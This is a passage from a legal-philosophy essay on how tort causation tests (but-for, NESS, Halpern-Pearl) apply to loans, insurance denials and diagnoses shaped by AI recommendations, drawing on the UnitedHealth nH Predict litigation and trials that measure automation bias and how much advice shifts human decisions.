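The law is more cautious about omissions than about acts, partly because there are so many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the Spanish Armada was defeated partly because no Martian spaceships came to its aid. People are usually not liable for failing to prevent a harm, even if acting would have prevented it. The exceptions are people with a special status (such as parents), people who have undertaken to help, and people who created the danger. An insurer that promises its customers a doctor's review has arguably undertaken to provide one.

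Suppose the vendor had a duty to test the model and the officer had a duty to review the file, and neither did. Whether either omission was a but-for cause depends on whether that check would have changed the decision without the other.

In one version, either check would have caught the mistake. Testing would have shown the vendor that the model confuses people with similar names, and the vendor would have fixed it. The officer would have noticed the stranger's name on the loan agreement. In the other version, the vendor could not have fixed the model but would have added a note to every doubtful match, and the officer could have caught the mistake only by reading that note. Let T be 1 if the vendor tests the model, and let W be 1 if the bank wrongly refuses the loan.

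| How the checks work | Equation | But-for causes | Usual liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either check would catch the mistake | W = min(1 − T, 1 − V) | Both omissions | Both parties |
| Only the two checks together would catch it | W = max(1 − T, 1 − V) | Neither omission | Neither party |

The equation in the bottom row has the same form as the one for the two merged fires, and both omissions are NESS causes. Courts impose liability for the fires, but according to the encyclopedia they mostly don't when two omissions were each enough to cause the harm. They never impose it if one of the absences was natural. For example, if a flood had destroyed the vendor's note, the officer would not be liable for failing to read it.

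A possible explanation is that each fire burns part of the house even if there is another fire, whereas an omission does nothing. We object to an omission only because the missing act would have prevented the harm, and here neither missing act would have done so by itself. This explanation has some merit, but it means that the applicant loses because two parties were careless instead of one.

According to the encyclopedia, preemption between omissions is conceptually impossible, so the vendor's omission did not preempt the officer's, even though it came months earlier. One fire can preempt another by arriving first, which a missing test can't do.

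The applicant may have better options. If the bank built the model itself, it had both duties and should be compared with a bank that performed both. That bank would have caught the mistake, so the applicant can win. Otherwise, the applicant can base the claim on what the parties did. The vendor supplied a wrong recommendation and the officer signed it. Both acts were but-for causes of the refusal. This argument works unless the court requires the refusal to depend on the careless aspect of each act.

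### When the system flags nothing

A missing warning can also be the reason a person doesn't check. Suppose the bank's officers used to phone every applicant's employer to confirm the payslip. The model now displays "no issues found" beside most files, and the officers phone only about the others. The model misses a forged payslip, so the officer doesn't phone, and the bank grants a loan that the borrower never repays.

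The phone call would have prevented the loan, and the model's clean result prevented the phone call. Philosophers call this double prevention. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prevents a lifeguard from saving a drowning swimmer. Courts often treat that person as having caused the death. But they treat some double preventions as merely allowing harm, and apply the stricter rules on omissions. Letting go of a rope you have been holding for someone might be an example.

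To see which treatment suits the model, compare the bank with another where officers never phoned employers:

| Bank's old practice | Result with no system | Result with a sound system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officers phoned every employer | Officer phones and refuses the loan | Officer phones and refuses the loan |
| Officers never phoned | Officer grants the loan | Officer phones and refuses the loan |

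At the bank that used to phone everyone, the clean result is a but-for cause of the loan in both comparisons. Selling that bank the model was a little like distracting a lifeguard. At the other bank, the clean result is a cause only in the comparison with a sound system, so the complaint against the vendor is that it failed to help. That complaint requires the vendor to have had a duty to help, which its contract with the bank may create.

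The officer's failure to phone is also a but-for cause. If the two omissions were independent, the vendor might be able to deny causation, but the officer failed to phone because the model flagged nothing, so a warning would have led to the call. Whether the officer was careless probably depends on what the bank had told its staff about the display.

The gap in liability returns if the bank uses two models and the officer phones only when both raise a warning. If both miss the forgery, neither clean result is a but-for cause. The encyclopedia reports that courts mostly impose no liability for double preventions of this kind either.

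### Colossus

Insurers were accused of substituting software for judgement long before modern AI. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many used a program called Colossus to value injury claims. It applied fixed rules and weights to the details of a claim and recommended a settlement. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026), by the personal-injury lawyer Rick Wagner, recounts that insurers called Colossus advisory and emphasised that their adjusters could depart from its figures. Litigation and investigations revealed that it still often put substantial pressure on settlements. State regulators investigated how Allstate used the program, and the company entered a multistate settlement.

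Wagner distinguishes assistance, in which a person evaluates the output and can reject it, from substitution, in which the output effectively determines the result even though a person nominally reviews it. Companies rarely write substitution into their policies. It usually develops because staff have too much work, or because disagreeing with the system is slow or bad for their careers. Wagner imagines a health insurer that lets adjusters ignore the system's warnings only if they document their reasons, but evaluates them on efficiency. Under the written policy, the adjusters decide, but in practice the system's output largely determines the decision.

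Wagner gives no figures for how often adjusters departed from Colossus, though, so the history doesn't show how close to rubber-stamping they came.

### Health insurance denials

Recent lawsuits against American health insurers provide some figures, though many are allegations. The best-known suit is against UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the claim that the companies used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. The program compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need.

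Potter (2026) describes the lead plaintiff's case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter critical of the industry. Gene Lokken, who was 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care after that, until he died. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is only a guide and that doctors make the coverage decisions.

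Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's predictions, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to the average, staff could still have extended some stays and shortened others.

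The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that those who did won about 90% of the time. People have cited the 90% figure as the program's "error rate", which is misleading because, on these numbers, appeals overturned fewer than two denials in every thousand, and the patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases. High reversal rates are common across the industry. In 2023, private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior approval, with or without AI. Patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

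Successful appeals are more useful as evidence about the omitted review because they show what somebody decided after looking at the case again, which is close to what a patient needs to prove. They aren't conclusive, because the patient may have supplied new documents. But if the file was the same, a successful appeal suggests that a proper review would have prevented the denial.

Plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit allege that a Cigna system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Nobody can read a medical file in a second, so if the allegation is true, it is excellent evidence that the doctors did not review the claims. But it can't show that a review would have changed the results. If a patient's plan plainly excluded the treatment, a doctor who spent an hour on the file would have denied the claim too.

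The UnitedHealth plaintiffs have found a way to avoid this problem. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), one measure of their loss is the amount they overpaid for their insurance, because their premiums were supposed to buy a claims review that nH Predict replaced. If so, the injury is the missing review, and a patient doesn't have to prove that a doctor would have approved the care. The drawback is that the price of the insurance may be far less than the cost of a year of care. The plaintiffs have proposed damages for breach of contract as an alternative.

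None of this has reached a jury. The contract claims survived UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* records that in September 2025 the court refused the company's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of its doctors. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the plaintiffs won at least part of what they wanted in six of seven categories. These include records of whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

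The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The new defence relies on a doctrine that stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator, so it targets the overpayment theory. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. In the Cigna case, a *Minute Order* (2026) scheduled arguments on the same issue to continue until February 2027. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

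### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

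Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's system misclassified the pedestrian, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin blames the design, because people who passively watch a mostly reliable system stop paying attention.

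But the driver's inattention was probably a but-for cause of the death. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. So the objection has to be that the driver took too much of the blame for a failure the company could have expected, not that the driver made no difference.

Htin's medical example is a clearer case of misplaced blame. Some AI tools detect tumours from patterns that no human can see. If the law requires a doctor to verify such a result by eye, the doctor can't comply. The doctor's failure to look closely is then not a but-for cause of a wrong diagnosis, because looking closely would not have prevented it.

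Critics of this idea can reply that a reviewer who accepts the role also accepts the blame. The usual rule on omissions makes an exception for people who undertake to check something, and an officer who is paid to review loans can't object to being held responsible for reviewing them. Blaming the reviewer may also be an intended result of human oversight. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, notes that scholars have given locating responsibility as one of its purposes, though he finds its value hard to demonstrate.

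The reply is right about a reviewer who had the time and information to do the job. But suppose the bank gives the officer 240 files a day, and reading one properly takes twenty minutes. Even the most diligent officer could read only 24 in an eight-hour day, so the chance of reaching any particular applicant's file was one in ten. The officer's failure to read that file therefore probably made no difference, even though the officer chose to take the job. The bank's failure to hire more officers did make a difference, if an officer who read the file would have noticed the mistake.

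The officer could still have refused to sign the other 216 files. If each signature certifies that someone has reviewed the file, it may also stop the branch manager from checking, just as the model's clean result stopped the phone call. The officer is then to blame for giving a false assurance, even though reading every file was impossible.

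## When the output is one of several sufficient inputs

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from two vendors and refuses a loan if either score is too low. Let A1 be 1 if the first vendor's score is too low and 0 otherwise, and define A2 the same way for the second vendor. Let D be 1 if the bank refuses and 0 otherwise, so that D = max(A1, A2). One applicant's scores are both too low, and the bank refuses the loan.

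Each vendor can truthfully say that the bank would have refused the loan even without its score. As with the two merged fires, neither score is a but-for cause of the refusal, but both are causes under the NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition.

An earlier event may still be a but-for cause. Suppose both vendors buy data from the same credit agency, which mistakenly recorded a missed payment, and this made both scores too low. Let E be 1 if the mistake is in the record. Then A1 = A2 = E, so D = E. Without the mistake, both scores would have been acceptable, so the mistake is a but-for cause of the refusal even though neither score is. A court that hears "the other score would have been enough" should find out whether the two scores had a common source.

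### A judgement never formed

The other sufficient input may be a judgement the officer never made. Suppose the officer signs a refusal because the model recommends it, without reading the file. If the model had been out of service, the officer would have read the file, disliked the applicant's irregular income and refused the loan.

The model's recommendation is not a but-for cause of the refusal when compared with no recommendation, which is the contrast used in the rest of this example. (It is a but-for cause when compared with a recommendation to grant the loan, because this officer would have followed that too.) But the officer acted only on the recommendation, and it preempted the officer's own judgement, just as it preempted the senior underwriter's refusal in the earlier example.

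The NESS test counts the recommendation as a cause. Whether it also counts the officer's own opinion depends on which variables we use. Let A be 1 if the model recommends refusal and 0 if it makes no recommendation, and let B be 1 if the officer would refuse this applicant unaided. The simplest equation for the refusal is D = max(A, B). This has the same form as the equation for the two scores, so B is also a cause of the refusal, even though it only describes what the officer would have done unaided.

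This mistake could matter a great deal in discrimination cases. Suppose the officer would have refused because of the applicant's religion, which is mentioned in the file, but never opened the file and didn't know the applicant's religion. The officer's prejudice then had no effect on this decision. Under the simple equation, the prejudice is still a cause of the refusal, and the applicant seems to have a discrimination claim.

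We can fix this by adding a variable J for the judgement itself, which is 1 if the officer actually concludes that the bank should refuse. This officer forms a view only when there is no recommendation, so J = min(B, 1 − A) and D = max(A, J). Here A is 1, so J is 0. B can affect the decision only through J, so under the NESS test B is no longer a cause, but the recommendation still is.

The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same answers with J, but it is more sensitive to how we describe the missing judgement. Suppose we instead add a variable V for whether the officer reviews the file, so that V = 1 − A and D = max(A, min(B, V)). The NESS test still excludes B, because B is sufficient only together with a review, which did not happen. But the Halpern-Pearl definition allows us to set A to 0 and V to 1. The refusal then depends on B, and the rest of the second clause is satisfied, so the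 prejudice is a cause again. The same feature made an unread recommendation a cause when an application lapsed.

The value of J may be hard to determine. An officer might see the recommendation, glance at the file, notice the irregular income and agree. If the officer would have objected to the income whatever the screen showed, there were two sufficient inputs, as with the two scores. If the officer objected to it only because of the recommendation, there was no independent judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts impose liability for a cause that preempts another, but not for the one it preempts. So whether the officer's prejudice counts can depend on whether the officer formed a view.

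### A panel of five

Suppose the bank sends applications for large loans to a panel of two officers and three AI systems. Each has one vote, the majority decides, and the panel refuses one application 5 to 0.

If the three systems are independent, changing any one vote would still leave a 4 to 1 refusal, so no vote is a but-for cause. Any three votes are sufficient for a refusal and any two are not, so all five votes are NESS causes. Each is also a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, because if we hold two of the other votes at "grant", the result depends on the vote in question. Halpern likewise concludes that every vote for the winner of an 11 to 0 election is a cause. The law seems to agree, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts impose liability in "mixed" cases, where any two of three or more factors are enough for the harm.

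Suppose the three systems are copies of one model that process the same file and always give the same answer. Let M be 1 if the model votes to refuse, and let P1 and P2 be the officers' votes. The model has three votes, so D is 1 if 3M + P1 + P2 is at least 3. Whatever the officers do, the total is at least 3 if M is 1 and at most 2 if M is 0, so D = M. The model is therefore a but-for cause of the refusal. Neither officer is a cause, because their votes are not needed to complete any sufficient set and could not change the result for any value of M.

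We could also describe the same bank with a separate variable for each copy's vote, so that C1, C2 and C3 each equal M. The model is still a but-for cause, because changing M changes all three votes. But one copy's vote and the two officers' votes are now a sufficient set, and each officer's vote is necessary to it. Changing only the description therefore makes both officers NESS causes again. They are also causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition, which allows us to hold two of the copies' votes at "grant".

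### One vote or three

Halpern discusses a similar problem in which two voters, one controlling eight votes and the other three, both support the winner. If neither can split their votes, only the voter with eight is a cause of the win. If they can, both voters are causes, because the three votes would decide the outcome if the other voter split theirs 4–4.

He suggests choosing a variable's possible values according to what could have been done. In an example from Wright, one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause an injury. If the first defendant can only switch the discharge on or off, the only values should be 0 and 15, and the second defendant is not a cause. If the first can control the amount, the values in between should also be included, and the second defendant is a cause.

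By the same reasoning, the copies should have separate variables if they could have voted differently from each other. This could happen if the bank gave them different instructions or different parts of the file, or if their answers were partly random. Otherwise, a single variable is better, because the copies cannot disagree.

This matches how much power the officers have. If both officers vote to grant the loan and the model votes to refuse it, the bank refuses it 3 to 2, and if the votes are reversed, the bank grants it 3 to 2. The officers never affect the result, even together. It would be odd to say that such a panel makes joint decisions, and hard to argue that the officers have the authority to change the decision, as California's rules on human involvement require.

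Wright would probably still count the officers as causes. His approach lets us truthfully say that the model cast "at least one" vote to refuse, and one vote guarantees a refusal only when combined with both officers' votes. But that description is true only because the model cast all three votes, and it could not have cast just one.

An officer who votes to refuse out of prejudice may still be responsible even if the copies had enough votes without them, but this does not require the officer's vote to be a cause. We can blame the officer for trying to bring about an unfair refusal, just as we blame someone who tries to poison another person and fails.

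A single variable, however, cannot represent a fault in only one copy, such as a corrupted file that changes one vote. Determining whether that fault mattered requires a separate variable for that copy. By Halpern's reasoning, the model should include one, because the fault shows that the copies can disagree.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

The models on a bank's panel may not be independent, even if the bank buys three different models rather than three copies of one, as it probably will. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did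 more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

A model's brand is also a poor guide to whether it is independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A bank that bought both could, in effect, be counting the same judgment twice.

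Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. The formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent models.

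With the same correlation, the three systems on the bank's panel would count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391), or about 1.7, independent votes. This figure is only illustrative, since judging sentences is a different task from judging loans, and it does not mean that we should use 1.7 variables. But it suggests that treating the panel as either three independent systems or one model is likely to be wrong.

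Other studies have also found that different models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

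Models can make the same mistake without sharing an origin, though, because almost any model is likely to give some wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for how likely other models were to give each wrong answer. Pairs among their 38 models then averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Some excess agreement remained, but much less than the raw figures suggest. The researchers also used a compression program to measure how much structure the models' written answers shared. The excess was about half as large for the pairs that shared the least (0.09) as for those that shared the most (0.17).

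This distinction affects what counts as the common cause. Suppose all three systems misread a bonus on a payslip as a deduction. If the payslip's layout would mislead almost any reader, the layout is the common cause. If the systems make the mistake because their developers trained them on the same mislabelled payslips, the training data is the common cause. In either case, removing the common cause might change all three votes, which would make it a but-for cause of the refusal even though no single vote is.

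These studies describe how models behave over many questions, so they cannot show why three systems agreed about one applicant. The systems may have agreed because they were right. To show that a shared fault caused their votes, the applicant would need evidence that all three made the same mistake about this file.

### When employers or lenders share a vendor

Many organisations may also depend on one vendor. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a vendor whose models score how applicants play online games. The models recommended or rejected each applicant, and employers typically did not consider applicants the models rejected. Employers shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two employers using the same model could get exactly the same score from both.

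Even applicants who faced different pymetrics models were rejected everywhere more often than independent decisions would predict. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found a pattern of rejections that fitted independent decisions. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured whether employers contacted the applicant. Also, pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so some of the excess may come from the shared input rather than from similar models.

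The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where applicants applied more widely to related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Banks that share a model could create the same problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives loan approvals as an example, but the paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens. The causal structure is the reverse of the panel's. Suppose an applicant applies to ten banks and would accept a loan from any of them. The applicant gets no loan only if all ten refuse, so each refusal is a but-for cause of having no loan, whether the banks use ten models or one. But if they use one, a single fault can be a but-for cause of all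 ten refusals.

A shared model also weakens a bank's defence that, because nine other banks refused the applicant, a sound model would have done so too. If all ten banks use the same faulty model, the other nine refusals are not independent evidence of what a sound model would have decided.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people worry too much about shared models shutting applicants out. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. Sharing an algorithm may change who those ten are, but not how many there are. This is a good reply to the claim that shared models increase unemployment. It applies less clearly to loans, because a bank may lend to everyone who passes a fixed threshold, so the number of loans is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with fixed thresholds,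 people are more likely to succeed when organisations use different algorithms.

Their argument also does not help a vendor defend itself against a claim by a single applicant. A faulty model may have caused that applicant to miss out, even if someone else would have missed out if the model had worked properly.

### Very small inputs

The NESS test counts redundant causes as causes, and one objection is that it counts too many. Suppose a bank adds up risk points from several tools and refuses any application with 50 or more. The main model gives an applicant 90 points, and a tool that checks spelling gives 1. On Wright's approach, the spelling tool is a cause of the refusal, because it is true that the main model gave "at least 49" points, and 49 is enough only with the extra point. An applicant seems to learn very little from a test that gives the same result for 1 point and for 90.

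Wright accepts this result and handles trivial contributions with a separate rule of liability. The case of the twenty-six mills supports him, since no mill would have caused the stench if trivial contributions were never causes. So an input isn't ruled out as a cause just because it is small.

Another reply is to reject Wright's way of dividing the 90 points. Puppe would treat them as one condition, which is sufficient without the spelling tool. Beckers's formal version gives the same result because it uses only the actual value of each variable. But the answer can then change, as with the applicant's mortgage and van loan, if the main model outputs its points in two parts, such as 49 for debts and 41 for income.

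Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, it matters whether the main model could have given 49 points. If the model can give any number from 0 to 100, we can hold its score at 49, and the refusal then depends on the spelling tool. We cannot do this if the model can give only 0 or 90. This definition is more principled, but it still does not exclude an input for being small.

Halpern's restriction to situations at least as normal as the actual one does not reliably exclude small inputs either. Suppose a score of 90 is rare, a score of 49 is common, and most applications have no spelling mistakes. Then the situation needed to show that the spelling tool mattered is more normal than the actual one, so the tool still counts as a cause. A law meant to exclude small inputs therefore needs an explicit threshold, such as Colorado's requirement that a factor be more than de minimis.

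### The tests compared

The table shows whether each item is a cause of the refusal. The NESS column uses Beckers's formal version, and Counterfactual NESS gives the same results. Wright would disagree about the last row, and probably about the officer's vote when the copies share one variable.

| Possible cause | But-for | NESS | Halpern-Pearl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either of two sufficient scores | No | Yes | Yes |
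| A mistake that made both scores too low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A recommendation the officer follows, when they would have refused unaided | No | Yes | Yes |
| The officer's disposition to refuse, with no variable for a judgement | No | Yes | Yes |
| The officer's disposition to refuse, with the variable J | No | No | No |
| Any vote on a panel with three independent systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| The shared model, when its three copies have one variable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
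| An officer's vote, when the copies have one variable | No | No | No |
| An officer's vote, when each copy has its own variable | No | Yes | Yes |
| One point from the spelling tool, when the main model's 90 points are one variable | No | No | Only if the main model could have given 49 |

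## How to find out whether advice changed a decision

Every test of causation depends on how the officer responds to the model, which somebody has to prove in a real dispute. The easiest evidence to collect is how often the two agree, but they can agree often without the model influencing the officer, because both use the same file.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how often decisions match an algorithm's recommendation when the decision-maker hasn't seen it. After an arrest, a court commissioner there decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. The county was testing the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make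 better decisions?*, report that decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the commissioner saw it and 69.9% when the commissioner did not, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points.

A tool can influence people's decisions even if they often disagree with its recommendations. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) compares New York City judges' decisions with the recommendations of a tool that assesses whether people should be released without bail. From 2021 to 2023 the tool recommended release without bail for 79% of people charged with violent felonies, and judges released 25% of them. Without the tool, they might have released even fewer.

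### Showing the advice in only some cases

The Dane County researchers could separate influence from agreement because chance determined in which cases the commissioner saw the recommendation. Court staff gave the commissioner a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. The two groups of cases were otherwise similar, so any difference in decisions larger than chance would produce must come from the printout.

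At first sight it had no effect. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases and found exactly 705 releases on a signed promise in each group. But Griffin, Danser and colleagues, in *Abbreviated Summary of Final Report*, conclude that the printout modestly shifted decisions towards its recommendations. Both findings can be true, as Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts show when we separate the cases by recommendation:

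| Recommendation | Cash bail when hidden | Cash bail when shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Release | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The printout seems to have made cash bail more common when it recommended cash bail and less common when it recommended release, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed. Either difference alone could be largely chance, but together they make up the 5.6-point rise in agreement with the recommendations, which is nearly three times its standard error.

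A similar trial in Utah, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing, found a clearer effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for 9,855 cases. When the tool recommended release, judges released about 20% of people if they had not seen the recommendation and 28% if they had. So the recommendation influenced judges even though they still overrode it most of the time.

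Trials of this kind can underestimate the effect. A commissioner who sees the scores in half of the cases may learn which factors affect the scores and apply that knowledge to the other half, which would make the two groups more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how a trial's design changes the effect it measures.

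Other trials randomise access to an AI system and leave people to decide what to ask it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did this with doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with a language model and 74% without one, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes better results from a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

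The outcome that researchers measure also matters. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training in its use, the second received the assistant with only general training, and the third received no assistant. They estimate that, in a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, the number of cases resolved rose by 6.3%. This is good evidence that the assistant changed how much work the courts did, but it doesn't show whether any ruling would have gone the other way without it.

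### Changing what the advice recommends

If an applicant complains that the advice was wrong, the useful comparison is with correct advice rather than no advice. Researchers can make this comparison by randomising what the advice says. They often do this to study automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If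 the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect of reading an error was probably larger still. But no group worked without recommendations, so the trial can't show whether flawed recommendations were worse than none.

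*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment that included both comparisons. The 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview, from résumés of similar quality with names and memberships that signalled race. They chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they saw no recommendations, or recommendations that favoured neither group. When the simulated AI system's recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. Because the candidates were so similar, participants had little other reason to choose one over another, so recommendations would probably matter less when one candidate is plainly better.

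The size of the effect also depends on who is deciding. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A bank could therefore object if an applicant used an experiment on trainees as evidence about a senior officer.

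### Recording a judgement first

In a third design, people record their own answer before they see the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 doctors who answered 736 questions about skin conditions. The doctors then saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

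When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, what mattered was whether the doctor thought a source supported the model's answer. Doctors who thought so abandoned their own answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who did not. (The researchers did not randomise the sources, so harder questions might explain part of this difference.)

This design comes closest to showing what the advice did in a single case, but it falls short of proof. The 15 and the 2 account for only 17 of the 23 right answers that doctors abandoned. In the other six cases the model's answer was also right, so the doctors weren't following it. They may have misread a source or had second thoughts. Recording an answer may also make people more reluctant to change it, so the advice might have more influence in ordinary use.

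Advice doesn't always help on balance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. They switched to the AI system's answer in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong.

The rate of harmful influence depends heavily on which cases we count. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists harmfully adopted a wrong AI output in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the output was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so pathologists harmfully adopted 10% of the wrong outputs. The 10% figure is the relevant one for a patient who received a wrong diagnosis after a wrong output.

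### From the average to one refusal

Suppose a bank runs a trial in which officers refuse 30% of applicants when they see the model's advice and 20% when they do not. An applicant refused by an officer who saw the advice wants to know whether the advice caused the refusal. The probability of necessity (PN) measures how likely this is. It is the chance that an officer who saw the advice and refused would not have refused without it.

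Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how far a trial can determine this. Let x mean that the officer sees the advice and x′ that they do not, and let y mean that the officer refuses and y′ that they do not. If chance determines who sees the advice, then

(P(y | x) − P(y | x′)) / P(y | x) ≤ PN ≤ min(P(y | x), P(y′ | x′)) / P(y | x)

where the lower bound is 0 if the subtraction gives a negative number. Here the lower bound is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30, or one third, and the upper bound is 0.30 / 0.30, or 1.

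The range is wide because we never see the same applicant both with and without the advice. The table shows two ways in which 100 applicants could produce the trial's figures:

| What would happen to the applicant | Advice causes the fewest refusals | Advice causes the most refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal with or without advice | 20 | 0 |
| Refusal only with advice | 10 | 30 |
| Refusal only without advice | 0 | 20 |
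| Loan with or without advice | 70 | 50 |
| Probability of necessity | 10/30 | 30/30 |

If the advice never prevents a refusal, the third row must be 0, and the probability is exactly one third. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity.

A probability of one third falls short of the civil standard, "more likely than not". Courts have often required proof that an exposure more than doubled the risk, which guarantees a probability of causation above one half. In this trial the advice multiplied refusals by only 1.5, so all 30 refused applicants would lose under that rule, although the advice caused at least 10 of the refusals. Tian and Pearl point out that the rule is conservative, because the true probability can exceed one half even when the risk has not doubled.

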